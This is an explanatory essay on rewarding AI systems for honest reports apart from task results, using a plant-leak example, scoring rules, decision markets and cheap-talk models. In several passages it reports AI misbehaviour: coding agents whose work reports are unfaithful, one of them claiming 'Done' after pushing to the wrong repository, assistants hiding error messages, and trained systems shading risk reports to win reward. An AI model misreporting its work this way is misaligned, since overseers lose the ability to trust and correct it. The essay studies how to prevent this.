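# Rewarding AI systems for honest reports separately from the results of their actions

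## The problem: the overseer reads a report, acts on it and sees one outcome

A separate honesty reward is one that an AI system earns for reporting honestly, apart from whatever it earns for getting things done. A report is any statement the AI makes about the world, its own conduct or how confident it is. The overseer reads the report, decides what to do and sets the rewards. It can be a person, an institution or another system that people already trust. The AI often knows things the overseer doesn't, and the overseer may have little information beyond the report. Much of the relevant theory comes from older work on forecasters and auctions, where one party also holds information that another needs.

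Some programmers already work this way, handing a task to a coding agent (an AI that edits files and runs commands by itself) and later reading its summary. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports from real sessions with the logs of the work. They found that 162 of the reports (37.24%) made at least one claim that the logs contradicted or did not support. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the rate may not hold elsewhere. In one case from the collection, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The change reached the right repository only after the user questioned the report. The study's labels don't show whether the agent lied or made a mistake, because the researchers compared claims with logs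 and did not assess what the agent believed.

### A sensor, a leak and a shutdown

Suppose an AI watches the sensors in an industrial plant. Each morning it reports the chance of a leak, and the overseer either shuts the plant for the day or lets it run. To the overseer, a normal day of running is worth 1 unit, an idle day is worth 0, and a day of running with a leak is worth −9. If the chance of a leak is p, running the plant is worth (1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p on average, so the overseer does best to shut it whenever p is above 10%. The AI, however, is rewarded for output. It gets 1 unit for each normal day of running and nothing for an idle day or a day with a leak.

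The AI doesn't see leaks directly. Suppose that conditions for a leak arise on 10% of days, and that the sensor is right 90% of the time in both cases: it gives an alarm on 90% of leak days and stays silent on 90% of the others. A thousand days then divide up like this:

| | Leak days | Leak-free days | Chance of a leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Silence | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |

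Although the sensor is 90% accurate, by Bayes' theorem an alarm means only a 50% chance of a leak, because the many safe days produce as many false alarms as the few days with leaks produce real ones. An AI that answers "leak" after every alarm will be wrong half the time because of the sensor's errors. An overseer who punished each wrong answer as a lie would mostly be punishing the AI for those errors.

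A second gap opens after the decision. If the overseer shuts the plant on all 180 alarm days, nobody learns on which 90 it would have leaked. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the standard examples, given in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), a bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer finds out how a candidate performs only after hiring them. Medicine has a related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes as the distortion that arises when only some patients get the test that settles whether they are ill. Doctors don't choose those patients at random, so the accuracy measured on them may not hold for everyone else.

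The plant's overseer can eventually detect an AI that always reports a low chance of a leak, but not one that always reports 50%. With the first AI, the plant keeps running and has about 100 leaks in a thousand days. A single leak wouldn't show that the AI was dishonest, since even with an honest AI the plant would have ten leaks after a silent sensor. A long record would show it. The second AI keeps the plant shut, so no outcome ever contradicts its reports. This is a problem for proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for stating their real probability, because they need an outcome to score against.

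### Truthful and honest

The arithmetic shows why matching the facts and matching one's beliefs have to be different standards. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a paper whose main theorem rules out any guarantee of honesty from feedback on behaviour alone, define both formally. Let Y be the fact in question, and let y be the AI's answer. The answer is truthful if and only if Y = y. It is honest if and only if y is the most probable value of Y by the AI's own lights:

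P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the AI observes), for every possible value y′.

The probability P comes from the AI's own model of the world. Because that model may be wrong, the AI may be unable to report truthfully, even though it can always report honestly.

The running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. At some point the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" whatever the weather, and the AI learns of this. A capable AI whose reward depends on the real weather then stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from how often it usually blows or from the other instruments. Its answer can be honest even if it turns out to be false. An AI that believes it is probably windy but still reports "no wind" is being dishonest, even if the day happens to be calm and the answer is true. An overseer who checks only whether answers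 are right would accept this dishonest answer and reject an honest one that turned out to be false.

Honest mistakes have two sources, which Friedl and colleagues illustrate with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. Nobody in that position could have done better. Another referee mistakenly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but his mistake comes from a false belief about the linesmen. Similarly, an AI at the plant that wrongly believed the sensor's alarms were random would honestly report 10% after every alarm. Rewarding honesty only ensures that the overseer hears what the AI believes, so someone still has to make the AI good at judging whether there is a leak.

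The plant example also shows a weakness in single-word answers. After an alarm, a leak is exactly as likely as no leak, so by the definition both "leak" and "no leak" are honest. If leaks occurred on 11% of days, an alarm would mean a 53% chance of a leak, and the only honest answer would be "leak". At 9%, it would mean a 47% chance, and the only honest answer would be "no leak". The overseer should shut the plant in all three cases, because the chance of a leak is far above 10%, but a best guess doesn't include that probability. Friedl and colleagues study best guesses because language models mostly answer that way, and they note that the definition would need adapting for questions about credence. For the plant, it can be adapted simply by defining an honest report as one that states the probability the AI actually holds.

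### What one reward for results teaches

Developers shape much of an AI's behaviour through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the AI's parameters, the very large set of numbers its behaviour depends on. The online essay *Models Don't Get Reward* describes the basic procedure. The AI acts many times, a reward function scores each run, and an algorithm called gradient descent then nudges the parameters to make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. The word "reward" can be misleading because the part of the system that chooses actions need never see the score, though some versions of the method train another component to predict it.

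What the trained system aims at, if anything, is a separate question. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that systems trained with common methods of this family don't, in general, aim at reward. In one much-discussed case, a game-playing AI learned in levels where reaching a coin also meant going right. When the coin was on the left, the AI still went right. Training had made the rewarded behaviour more likely, but that behaviour was consistent with aiming for the coin or aiming to go right.

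An AI can therefore learn to report dishonestly without scheming. On alarm days early in training, it will sometimes report 50% and sometimes, through random variation, 2%. A report of 50% leads to a shutdown and zero reward. A report of 2% keeps the plant running and earns one unit half the time. Gradient descent makes the 2% report more common, and no step in the procedure checks what the AI believed. Over a thousand days, an honest AI earns 810 units of reward, while one that always reports a low chance earns 900. The overseer, who also bears the losses from leaks, gets 720 units from the honest AI and zero from the other.

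A simple inequality describes that gap between what the overseer gets and what the reward measures. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training in which people judge an AI's behaviour from partial observations, and *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates one consequence. If a worse policy looks best, the evaluation must overrate it by more than it overrates the truly best policy, and the difference must be at least as large as the real loss. In the plant, the output reward overrates honest reporting by 90 units (810 against 720) and constant reassurance by 900. The difference is 810 units, more than the 720 the overseer loses, so constant reassurance scores higher only because of evaluation error.

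Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. If the user takes a log without errors as a good sign, their feedback trains the AI to hide errors. A more suspicious user would not reward this, so the result depends on how people interpret a log without errors. The analysis leaves out cases where the AI itself tells people how things turned out, such as an asset manager that assures its client that a shrinking portfolio is growing. The plant is such a case, and probably a harder one, because before the decision the overseer knows only what the AI chose to report about the risk.

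Direct experimental evidence that rewarding results degrades reports is suggestive but limited. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small language models write sales pitches from real product descriptions, let simulated customers choose between pairs of pitches, and fine-tuned the models on the winners. Misrepresentation of the products rose from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches in one model and from 2.28% to 2.41% in the other. These rates are low, and the model with the larger rise in misrepresentation had the smaller gain in sales. It finished only 0.08 percentage points above an even split against its version from before fine-tuning, while the other model finished 6.26 points above. Selecting for results increased misrepresentation in both models, as expected, but it's hard to say that the false claims produced the sales.

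Correcting the reward for results would not be enough to make the AI report accurately. If the AI also loses nine units for every leak, its reward matches the overseer's interests exactly. This is an improvement, because constant reassurance now earns nothing. But reports of 11% and 95% both shut the plant and so earn the same, which leaves the AI no incentive to choose the accurate one. A nervous overseer might also shut the plant at anything above 1%. An honest 1.2% after a silent sensor would then keep the plant idle all year, while a false 0.5% would let it run on the 820 silent days and earn the full 720 units. The AI therefore learns to misreport in the overseer's own interest. It reports whatever leads to the rewarded decision, so the overseer no longer makes the decision, despite believing they do.

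### Three conditions for separation

Paying for honesty separately is meant to break this link. For the separation to be real, three things have to hold:

1. The score for the report ignores how well the task went.
2. The reward for the task ignores what the report admits.
3. The report does not change the AI's later prospects.

The score for the report may still depend on facts. The overseer has to know whether a leak occurred to judge a stated probability of one. But the overseer must not score a report higher because the day was profitable, or score an accurate account of a failure lower because the task failed.

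If the task reward depends on the report, the AI can learn to misreport. It learns to leave out faults if admitting them lowers the reward, and to claim success if doing so raises it. Yang and colleagues point to a simulator, trained to predict what software tools would return, that learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. The judge's scores went up, but the predictions did not become more accurate.

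Yang and colleagues propose a test for coding agents that covers these two conditions together. The test keeps the record of the work fixed and attaches three different reports to it: one that overstates what the agent did, one that is faithful, and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same task credit and differ only in their reporting scores. The test includes the hedged report because a score that only punishes false claims rewards saying as little as possible. For example, one agent reported adding an explanatory tooltip in seven places but had missed one of them, a button on a chart. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work the agent had done. A faithful correction would still report the finished places and say that the button lacks the tooltip. The test is still a proposal, and its effect on training is untested.

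Keeping the report from affecting the AI's later prospects is the hardest condition to meet, and the theory of honest reporting depends on it. The coding test can hold the work fixed because the agent finishes before it reports, but the plant's AI reports before the day's output is produced. Even if the overseer leaves the report out of the output formula, an honest report of 50% will still leave the plant idle and the AI without output. A coding agent's admission can have similar consequences. A user who reads that the agent cheated on the tests may throw the work away, and a developer may retrain or replace the system. The AI then has a stake in the decision, meaning something to gain or lose from it besides its score for accuracy. The overseer could remove that stake by promising never to act on reports, but it asks for reports in order to act on them.

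After an alarm at the plant, the AI gets an expected half unit of output if it falsely reports 2% and none if it honestly reports 50%. A separate honesty reward therefore has to favor the honest report by at least half a unit, even though that report shuts the plant and leaves no outcome to score.

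## Theory: paying for accuracy when only the chosen action is tested

A simple reward for accuracy makes an AI that cares only about its score honest on questions that don't affect the overseer's decision. But when the report determines which action the overseer takes, the same reward can give the AI a reason to misreport. This can happen even though such an AI should be the easiest kind to reward for honesty. It has no interest in the plant's output, so the reward doesn't have to outweigh the half unit to be gained by hiding a likely leak.

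### The Brier score

The standard payment for a stated probability is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. The AI states a probability r that some event will happen. Let x be 1 if the event then happens and 0 if it doesn't. The AI's loss is (r − x)², and a lower loss is better. An AI that believes the chance is p expects a loss of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

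The report r appears only in (r − p)², which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. Reporting the real probability is therefore the only way to minimize the expected loss, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. The other term, p(1 − p), is the loss that even an honest AI expects, which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose for now that the plant's overseer inspects the pipes every evening and so learns whether the conditions for a leak arose, even on idle days. After an alarm, an honest report of 50% has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.50 for reporting a leak as certain and 0.48 for falsely reporting 2%. Over a thousand days, the honest AI's loss averages 0.055 a day. An AI that treats the sensor as infallible is wrong on 100 of those days and averages 0.10, while one that ignores the sensor and always reports 10% averages 0.09. The AI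 therefore does best by doubting the sensor exactly as much as the sensor's record warrants, and the overseer no longer punishes it for every false alarm. The score also depends on the sensor's quality, so if the sensor were right 99% of the time, the honest AI's average loss would fall to about 0.009.

There are many other strictly proper rules, such as the logarithmic score, which sets the AI's reward to the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. Developers train language models on the same quantity with its sign reversed. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe the structure these rules share. For any strictly proper rule, plotting an honest forecaster's expected score against its belief gives a strictly convex curve, one that bends upward everywhere. The Brier score's curve is lowest at 50% and rises towards both ends, so the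 AI expects a higher score when the event is more predictable. This does no harm while the question is fixed, because the AI can't make the event more predictable.

The guarantee of honesty depends on neither the forecaster nor the person paying being able to influence the predicted event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites McCarthy, who stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. An overseer who asks for a forecast in order to decide what to do breaks it.

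### When the report picks the action

Suppose the overseer must choose between two actions, A and B, and asks the AI how likely each is to succeed. The overseer's decision rule is to take whichever action has the higher stated chance. The AI knows that A would succeed 60% of the time and B 10%. The overseer then sees how the chosen action turned out and uses the Brier score to grade only the AI's forecast for that action.

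If the AI reports honestly, the overseer takes A and the AI's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it reports 5% for A and an honest 10% for B, the overseer takes B and the AI's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Understating A cuts the AI's expected loss by 0.15, but it also cuts the overseer's chance of success from 60% to 10%. The AI's record still looks accurate, because B succeeds one time in ten, as the AI predicted, and nobody tries A to test the false 5%.

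The AI has a reason to steer the overseer away from the better action when that action is also the less predictable one. If A succeeded 95% of the time, the AI would lose about 0.05 by reporting honestly, and it would have no reason to steer the overseer towards B. At the plant, without the evening inspections, scoring only for accuracy has the opposite effect to a reward for output. If idle days aren't scored, the AI does best to exaggerate the risk and shut the plant, because it loses nothing on those days.

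Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They proved that no deterministic decision rule, meaning one that always turns the same report into the same action, has a strictly proper scoring rule. Part of the reason is that no score can give the AI a strict incentive to be honest about an action the overseer is sure not to take. Chen and Kash therefore also work with a weaker standard, quasi-strict properness, which requires a strict incentive for honesty only about the actions the overseer might take. The AI may misreport the others if that doesn't change the decision. The plain Brier score fails even this standard in the example, because the false 5% does change the decision.

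The same problem affects decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 as a way to combine the knowledge of many forecasters. In one common design, each trader replaces the market's current forecast with a new one and earns the improvement in score. A decision market has a separate forecast for every action, and Hanson suggested voiding all trades on the actions that the overseer doesn't take. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is one third. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, voids the solar trades and pays the trader nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has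 no chance of profit, the company invests in solar, which is the worse investment, and the trader can expect to earn 2/9.

### Trying the disfavoured action at random

Chen and colleagues repair the incentive with two changes. The overseer takes every action with some probability greater than zero, and divides the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. If R(a) is the probability of taking action a and L(a) is the expected Brier loss on the forecast for a, the AI's total expected loss is

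R(A) × L(A)/R(A) + R(B) × L(B)/R(B) = L(A) + L(B).

The overseer rarely tests forecasts about an action it rarely takes, but it gives those tests proportionally more weight. The probabilities cancel, so the AI expects the same loss as if the overseer tested both actions every time, and it can't reduce that loss by changing which action looks better. The paper compares the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

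Suppose the overseer takes the action with the higher stated chance 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The AI's expected losses are then as follows:

| Overseer's method | Honest report (A 60%, B 10%) | False report (A 5%, B 10%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the better-looking action | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Take the other 5% of the time, ordinary Brier loss | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Take the other 5% of the time, loss divided by probability | 0.33 | 0.63 |

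Randomising alone hardly helps, because the AI still does better by lying (middle row). With the division, the AI loses an extra 0.30 by lying, the square of its 55-point misstatement about A (0.55² ≈ 0.30).

Chen and Kash had earlier found that a randomised rule can make a decision market worse. In their example, the true chances of success are 80% and 70%, and the market already shows both correctly. The next trader still does best by changing both forecasts to 75%, which leaves the overseer no basis for choosing. They left open whether any randomised rule could give traders good incentives. Dividing by the probability does so for traders who consider only their current trade, because it makes the expected score of each forecast independent of what the overseer does.

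This requires the overseer to make some bad decisions. With honest reports, it now takes B on one occasion in twenty, and its success rate falls from 60% to 57.5%. In the plant example, the overseer can test a forecast of a leak only by running the plant, so it would have to do this on 5% of alarm days, or nine days in a thousand, knowing each time that the chance of a leak was 50%. Leaks would occur on four or five of those nine days, and the overseer would lose an expected 36 of the 720 units it could otherwise earn.

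The other drawback is variance. If the overseer always took A, the honest AI's loss on a single decision would have a standard deviation of about 0.10. With the 5% test and the division, it is about 1.13, more than three times the average loss. Most of this comes from the one decision in 200 on which the overseer takes B and it succeeds, which gives the AI a loss of 16.2 for an honest forecast. Cutting the test to one decision in a thousand would spare the overseer most of the bad actions but raise that loss to 810. The expected values would stay the same, but a training process would need far more decisions to learn from them. Hudson (2025) raises this objection in *Joint Scoring Rules*, noting that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

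Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes an insurance mechanism that moves the risk from whoever runs the market to a third party that doesn't mind variance. This may help when the rewards are money, but it wouldn't reduce the noise in a training signal. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, provide some evidence that agents can learn under such scores. They used strictly proper decision scoring rules to train agents on a task where the system repeatedly sees a situation and picks one action, but only in simulations, where bad actions have no real consequences.

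The harder problem is probably commitment. Chen and colleagues call a promise to take undesirable actions "possibly noncredible". The AI only needs to believe that the overseer might test any action and will weight the scores correctly, and the overseer can choose the exact probabilities after reading the report. But if the AI suspects that nobody will run a plant that is likely to leak, it no longer has a reason to be honest about alarm days. The overseer can't avoid this with a better formula, because the proof for markets requires every action to have some chance of being chosen. For a single forecaster, the exceptions to this requirement are so sparse that an arbitrarily small change in the report removes them.

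### A share in the result

An overseer who won't gamble can instead ask the AI for a recommendation, always follow it and pay the AI a percentage of the profit. Chen and colleagues analyse this scheme, which works for any overseer who wants the highest expected value, because the AI expects to earn most by recommending the action with the highest expected profit. The overseer may also want a forecast of what that action will lead to. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how much of that forecast the overseer can pay for without giving the AI a reason to recommend a worse action.

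Their answer is only the expected value of the recommended action. If the overseer rewards accuracy about any other detail of the results, the AI will prefer actions whose details are easy to predict. They illustrate this with the quadratic score, a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. Suppose the best action leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. An honest forecast scores 1/4 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the AI would recommend the bad action and forecast its outcome honestly.

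Oesterheld and Conitzer then show that every payment that avoids this problem amounts to giving or selling the AI shares in the overseer's project. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the overseer sells fractions of a share at a price that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the AI buys up to a whole share. An AI that recommends A values a share at 0.6, so it buys until the price reaches 0.6. It pays 0.18 for 0.6 of a share and expects to get back 0.36, a profit of 0.18. If it recommended B, it would buy a tenth of a share and expect a profit of 0.005. The AI therefore wants to recommend A, and the overseer can tell from the amount it buys that it gives A a 60% chance of success.

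Doubling these payments gives the rule that Othman and Sandholm had derived for cases with two outcomes. An AI that states a chance r gets 2r − r² after a success and −r² after a failure. A little algebra makes the rule look more familiar:

after a success: 1 − (1 − r)²; after a failure: 0 − (0 − r)².

This is the ordinary Brier loss plus a bonus of 1 for succeeding. Moving from A to B still lowers the AI's Brier loss by 0.15, but now also lowers its expected bonus by 0.5.

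This is awkward for a separate honesty reward, whose score is supposed to ignore how well the task went. With one AI, an overseer who always takes the best-looking action, and a score based on that action's result, the AI must score higher when the overseer does better. The score may still be excellent, but it isn't separate from the reward for results, and it depends on the overseer measuring results correctly. Hudson objects that people often can't specify what they value well enough to define such a score, and that some actions might change the overseer's values or ability to report them. Oesterheld and Conitzer's result also assumes an overseer who always follows the recommendation, unlike the nervous overseer at the plant.

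The limit on what the overseer can learn also matters in practice. With only two possible outcomes, the overseer can work out their probabilities from the expected value. This no longer works if the plant can also have a small leak, which makes a day worth −1. A day with a 25% chance of a small leak and a day with a 5% chance of a large one are both worth 0.5 on average. The overseer might want emergency crews standing by only on the day with the risk of a large leak, but a payment in shares gives the AI no strict incentive to distinguish the two days.

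Some questions escape the restriction. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model the overseer privately observes some evidence before acting, and an ordinary Brier score can pay the AI for predicting that evidence without distorting the recommendation. The evening inspections at the plant have a similar advantage, because they reveal whether the conditions for a leak arose whatever the overseer decided. An overseer who wants to keep honesty pay separate should therefore look first for facts that it will learn in any case. (Paying for deliberate checks on the others is a subject of its own.)

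Using shares with several advisers brings further restrictions. No adviser may hold a position that gains when the project fails, so the overseer can't allow short-selling. It also can't pay advisers according to how far they changed its mind, as a prediction market does, at least when an adviser's private information might imply anything about the actions. An adviser must earn the same for any two pieces of information that imply the same expected value, even if one changes the decision and the other changes nothing.

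### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson still rewards accuracy, but adds a second AI forecaster so that the overseer can always take the best action. Each AI's score is its accuracy minus its rival's, or minus the rivals' average accuracy if there are several, so the scores always sum to zero. An easily predicted action makes both AIs more accurate by the same amount, so neither gains from steering the overseer towards it.

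In the example with A and B, suppose that two AIs both know the true chances and that the overseer takes the action with the highest chance stated by either. If both are honest, the overseer takes A and each scores zero. If one reports 5% for A while its rival honestly reports 60%, the overseer still takes A, and the dishonest AI loses 0.30 to its rival. If both report 5% for A, the overseer takes B and both score zero, but either could then gain 0.30 by reporting 60%, because the overseer would take A. An AI that exaggerates by reporting 90% for B gets B chosen and loses 0.64 to an honest rival. So in every equilibrium, where neither AI can gain by changing its report alone, the overseer takes A and both AIs report A's chance honestly.

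The score doesn't use the overseer's preferences over outcomes, which is its main advantage over shares. Hudson calls such rules symmetric and proves that the only symmetric rules that can give the incentive are those with this zero-sum form, with or without an added term that the AI can't influence. An overseer is therefore unlikely to create the incentive by accident. If the overseer wants to randomise to learn about other actions, it can draw only from actions it would be willing to take and doesn't have to include catastrophic ones.

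The AIs still have less incentive to be honest about the actions not taken. They gain nothing by lying about B, but they usually lose nothing either, unless the lie is large enough for a rival to exploit by getting B chosen. Hudson also describes a decision rule that makes honesty strictly best for every action. Under this rule, if the AIs disagree about any actions, the overseer takes one of them. But any noise in the forecasts makes the rule pick actions at random.

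The proofs make the strong assumption that all the AIs know the same true probabilities. Suppose two AIs know that B succeeds 60% of the time, but only one knows whether A succeeds 50% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely. The less informed AI honestly reports 70% for A. When A's chance is really 50%, the better informed AI honestly reports 50%, but the overseer uses the higher forecast to protect against understatement, so it takes A even though B is more likely to succeed. With two AIs, the overseer could average the forecasts instead, and Hudson shows that this also works when both know the truth. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest AI may not be able to outweigh the others. An earlier version of the paper (Hudson 2024) shows that averaging works again if groups of AIs can coordinate their reports, since all the others together can expose one AI's lie and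 raise their own scores by doing so. These results don't cover AIs that gain something from the decision itself, because the zero-sum score doesn't cancel that gain.

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks improve their scores by influencing the choice of action. Without the zero-sum score, they became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The simulated overseer's results levelled off at the same point. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy kept improving, and so did the overseer's results. The rival prediction came from the same network, so the method doesn't need a second system. In one version, the two predictions differed slightly because random parts of the network were switched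 off each time, and this did no visible harm. That is mildly reassuring about small differences in information, but the method might not work as well for two AIs with very different sources.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

So far the forecast has mattered only through the overseer's choice between actions, and the overseer could ask about each action separately. But a single forecast can also change the outcome it describes. Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is accurate for these patients, because any forecast above 70% triggers the care and is then too high, and any forecast of 70% or below is too low. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, at which the patients get no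 extra care and 90% of them die.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in general. In its notation, f(p) is the probability the AI would believe after announcing p. An announcement is honest if the AI still believes it after making it, so that f(p) = p. Such a p is called a fixed point. If f has no sudden jumps, at least one fixed point exists. The intensive care unit has none because its threshold creates a jump.

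Even a unique fixed point may not give the best score. For example, suppose a bank's chance of a run is 30% plus half of whatever probability the AI announces, because depositors read the forecast. The fixed point is 60%, since 30% plus half of 60% is 60%, and the AI's expected Brier loss there is 0.24. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the chance rises to 80% and its expected loss falls to 0.20. This forecast is 20 percentage points too high and makes the run more likely, but it scores better because an 80% chance is more predictable than a 60% one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point.

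The possible error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the error is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. For the bank, that limit is 0.5 × 50 = 25 points, not much above the actual error of 20. For any tolerance above zero, an overseer that knows an upper limit on the influence can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the error of the best-scoring report within that tolerance.

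The rules that achieve this are hard to use, because the penalty for a small misstatement grows exponentially as the probability rises. For an influence like the one at the bank and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula in the paper penalizes the same small misstatement about 360 times as heavily near two thirds as near one half. An AI trained on such a score might learn to forecast well near two thirds and hardly at all near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the penalties vary exponentially in this way under every rule that meets the same guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error below a certain size for every possible influence of a given strength. For weak influences, that size grows at least in proportion to the strength.

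To estimate the size of the errors, the researchers simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 1,000 randomly drawn influences and the quadratic score. They stopped 52 runs that took too long, leaving 948. The best-scoring report differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.100 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. This is about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In half of the runs the distance was below 0.076, so a minority of runs with large errors pulls the average up. The best-scoring report was farther from the fixed point, at 0.152 on average. The influences were random and often strong, so these figures can't be used to predict a real forecaster's errors, but misreporting doesn't seem to be confined to contrived examples.

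Changing what the AI optimises works better than changing the score. Each round of training can treat the latest probabilities as given and move the forecast towards them, without crediting the AI for having changed them. At the bank, a forecast of 100% produces an 80% chance of a run, so the next forecast is 80%. The forecasts after that are 70% and 65%, and they continue to approach the honest 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. However, the protection may not last outside training. Hudson warns that an AI trained only on historical data could still learn to search for whatever forecast scores best, and do so once its forecasts begin to affect events.

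There may also be several honest forecasts. In another bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the forecast affects the probability being forecast, and the two match at three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. Training that repeatedly moves the forecast towards the latest probability will end at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. Both forecasts are honest, but whether the bank probably survives depends on where training starts.

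## Theory: an AI that wants a particular decision

The plant's AI wants the plant to run because it gets credit for output only on days the plant runs. An AI with such a stake has a reason to misreport even if the overseer eventually sees every outcome. There are several remedies, most of which depend on what the overseer knows about the stake.

### With no honesty reward at all

If the two sides' interests are close enough, the overseer can learn something without rewarding honesty. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because sending a message carries no penalty and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) restates it to test language models against it.

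Suppose a project needs a share ω of a fund, where ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an AI knows ω. The overseer reads the AI's message and gives the project a share a. The overseer's loss is (a − ω)², so it wants to give exactly what the project needs. The AI's loss is (a − ω − b)², where its bias b is how much it wants the project overfunded.

If the AI has a bias of 0.12 and the overseer takes its exact reports at face value, the AI adds 0.12 to each one. An overseer who knows this will subtract 0.12, and the AI will then add 0.24. These adjustments never settle as long as the overseer responds differently to every number, so the overseer can't rely on exact reports.

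Vaguer reports can be stable. In equilibrium, the AI reveals only which of several intervals contains ω. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, and with N intervals the first has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. Since that length must be positive, the largest possible number of intervals is

N = −1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

A bias of 0.01 allows seven distinguishable messages, 0.04 allows four, and 0.08 allows three. With a bias of 0.25 or more, there is only one, so the overseer learns nothing.

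A bias of 0.12 allows two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". The overseer gives the project the middle of the reported interval, 0.13 or 0.63. An AI that sees that ω is 0.26 would like the project to get 0.38, halfway between those two amounts, so it doesn't care which message it sends. It prefers 0.13 if ω is lower and 0.63 if ω is higher. It therefore has no reason to lie about the interval, although it would lie about anything more precise.

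This vagueness leaves both sides worse off. The overseer's average squared error is 0.035, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing and zero if it heard the truth. The AI's average loss is 0.050, but would be 0.014 if the AI could commit to exact, honest reports. It can't, because once the overseer believed such reports, the AI would gain by exaggerating.

The overseer has to know the size and direction of the bias to interpret the messages. Even then, the messages are useful only because the AI doesn't always want the largest amount. At the plant, an AI rewarded only for output wants the plant to run on any day when a leak isn't certain. If some message leads the overseer to run the plant, the AI sends it every day, so the overseer learns nothing and loses all of the 720 units it would have gained from honest reports.

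### An AI that learns what to say

Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium assumes that the AI has already found its best strategy. A trained AI learns its strategy by trial and error and can end up with a different one. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replace the sender with a tabular Q-learning algorithm, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table of estimated payoffs for every combination of fact and message. It usually sends the message with the highest estimated payoff and occasionally tries another at random.

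They prove that if the AI has more than a very small bias, this learning never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the AI used the same message or messages for all high values of ω and kept changing its messages for the lower ones. For each low value, it learned to send a message it had previously used for a higher one. Eventually this left one message that the AI sent only in random experiments. That message carried no information about ω, so the overseer responded to it with a middling action. This action appealed to the AI for middling values, so it started using the message again, and the cycle continued.

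At any one moment, these changing messages came close to revealing the lower values. Over 1,000 simulated runs, both sides did better on average than in the best static equilibrium. Learning can therefore make reports more informative than the theory of fully strategic senders predicts, even with no reward for honesty.

This depends on a very well-informed overseer, which in the main model always knows the AI's current reporting policy and responds optimally. Knowing what each message currently means is probably harder than working out the AI's bias, which the overseer doesn't have to do. Calvano and colleagues show that the results also hold for an overseer that has to learn these meanings, provided it learns faster than the AI. If it learns more slowly, they expect less informative reports, because the AI would exploit the overseer's outdated understanding of its messages.

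### Deducting what the decision is worth

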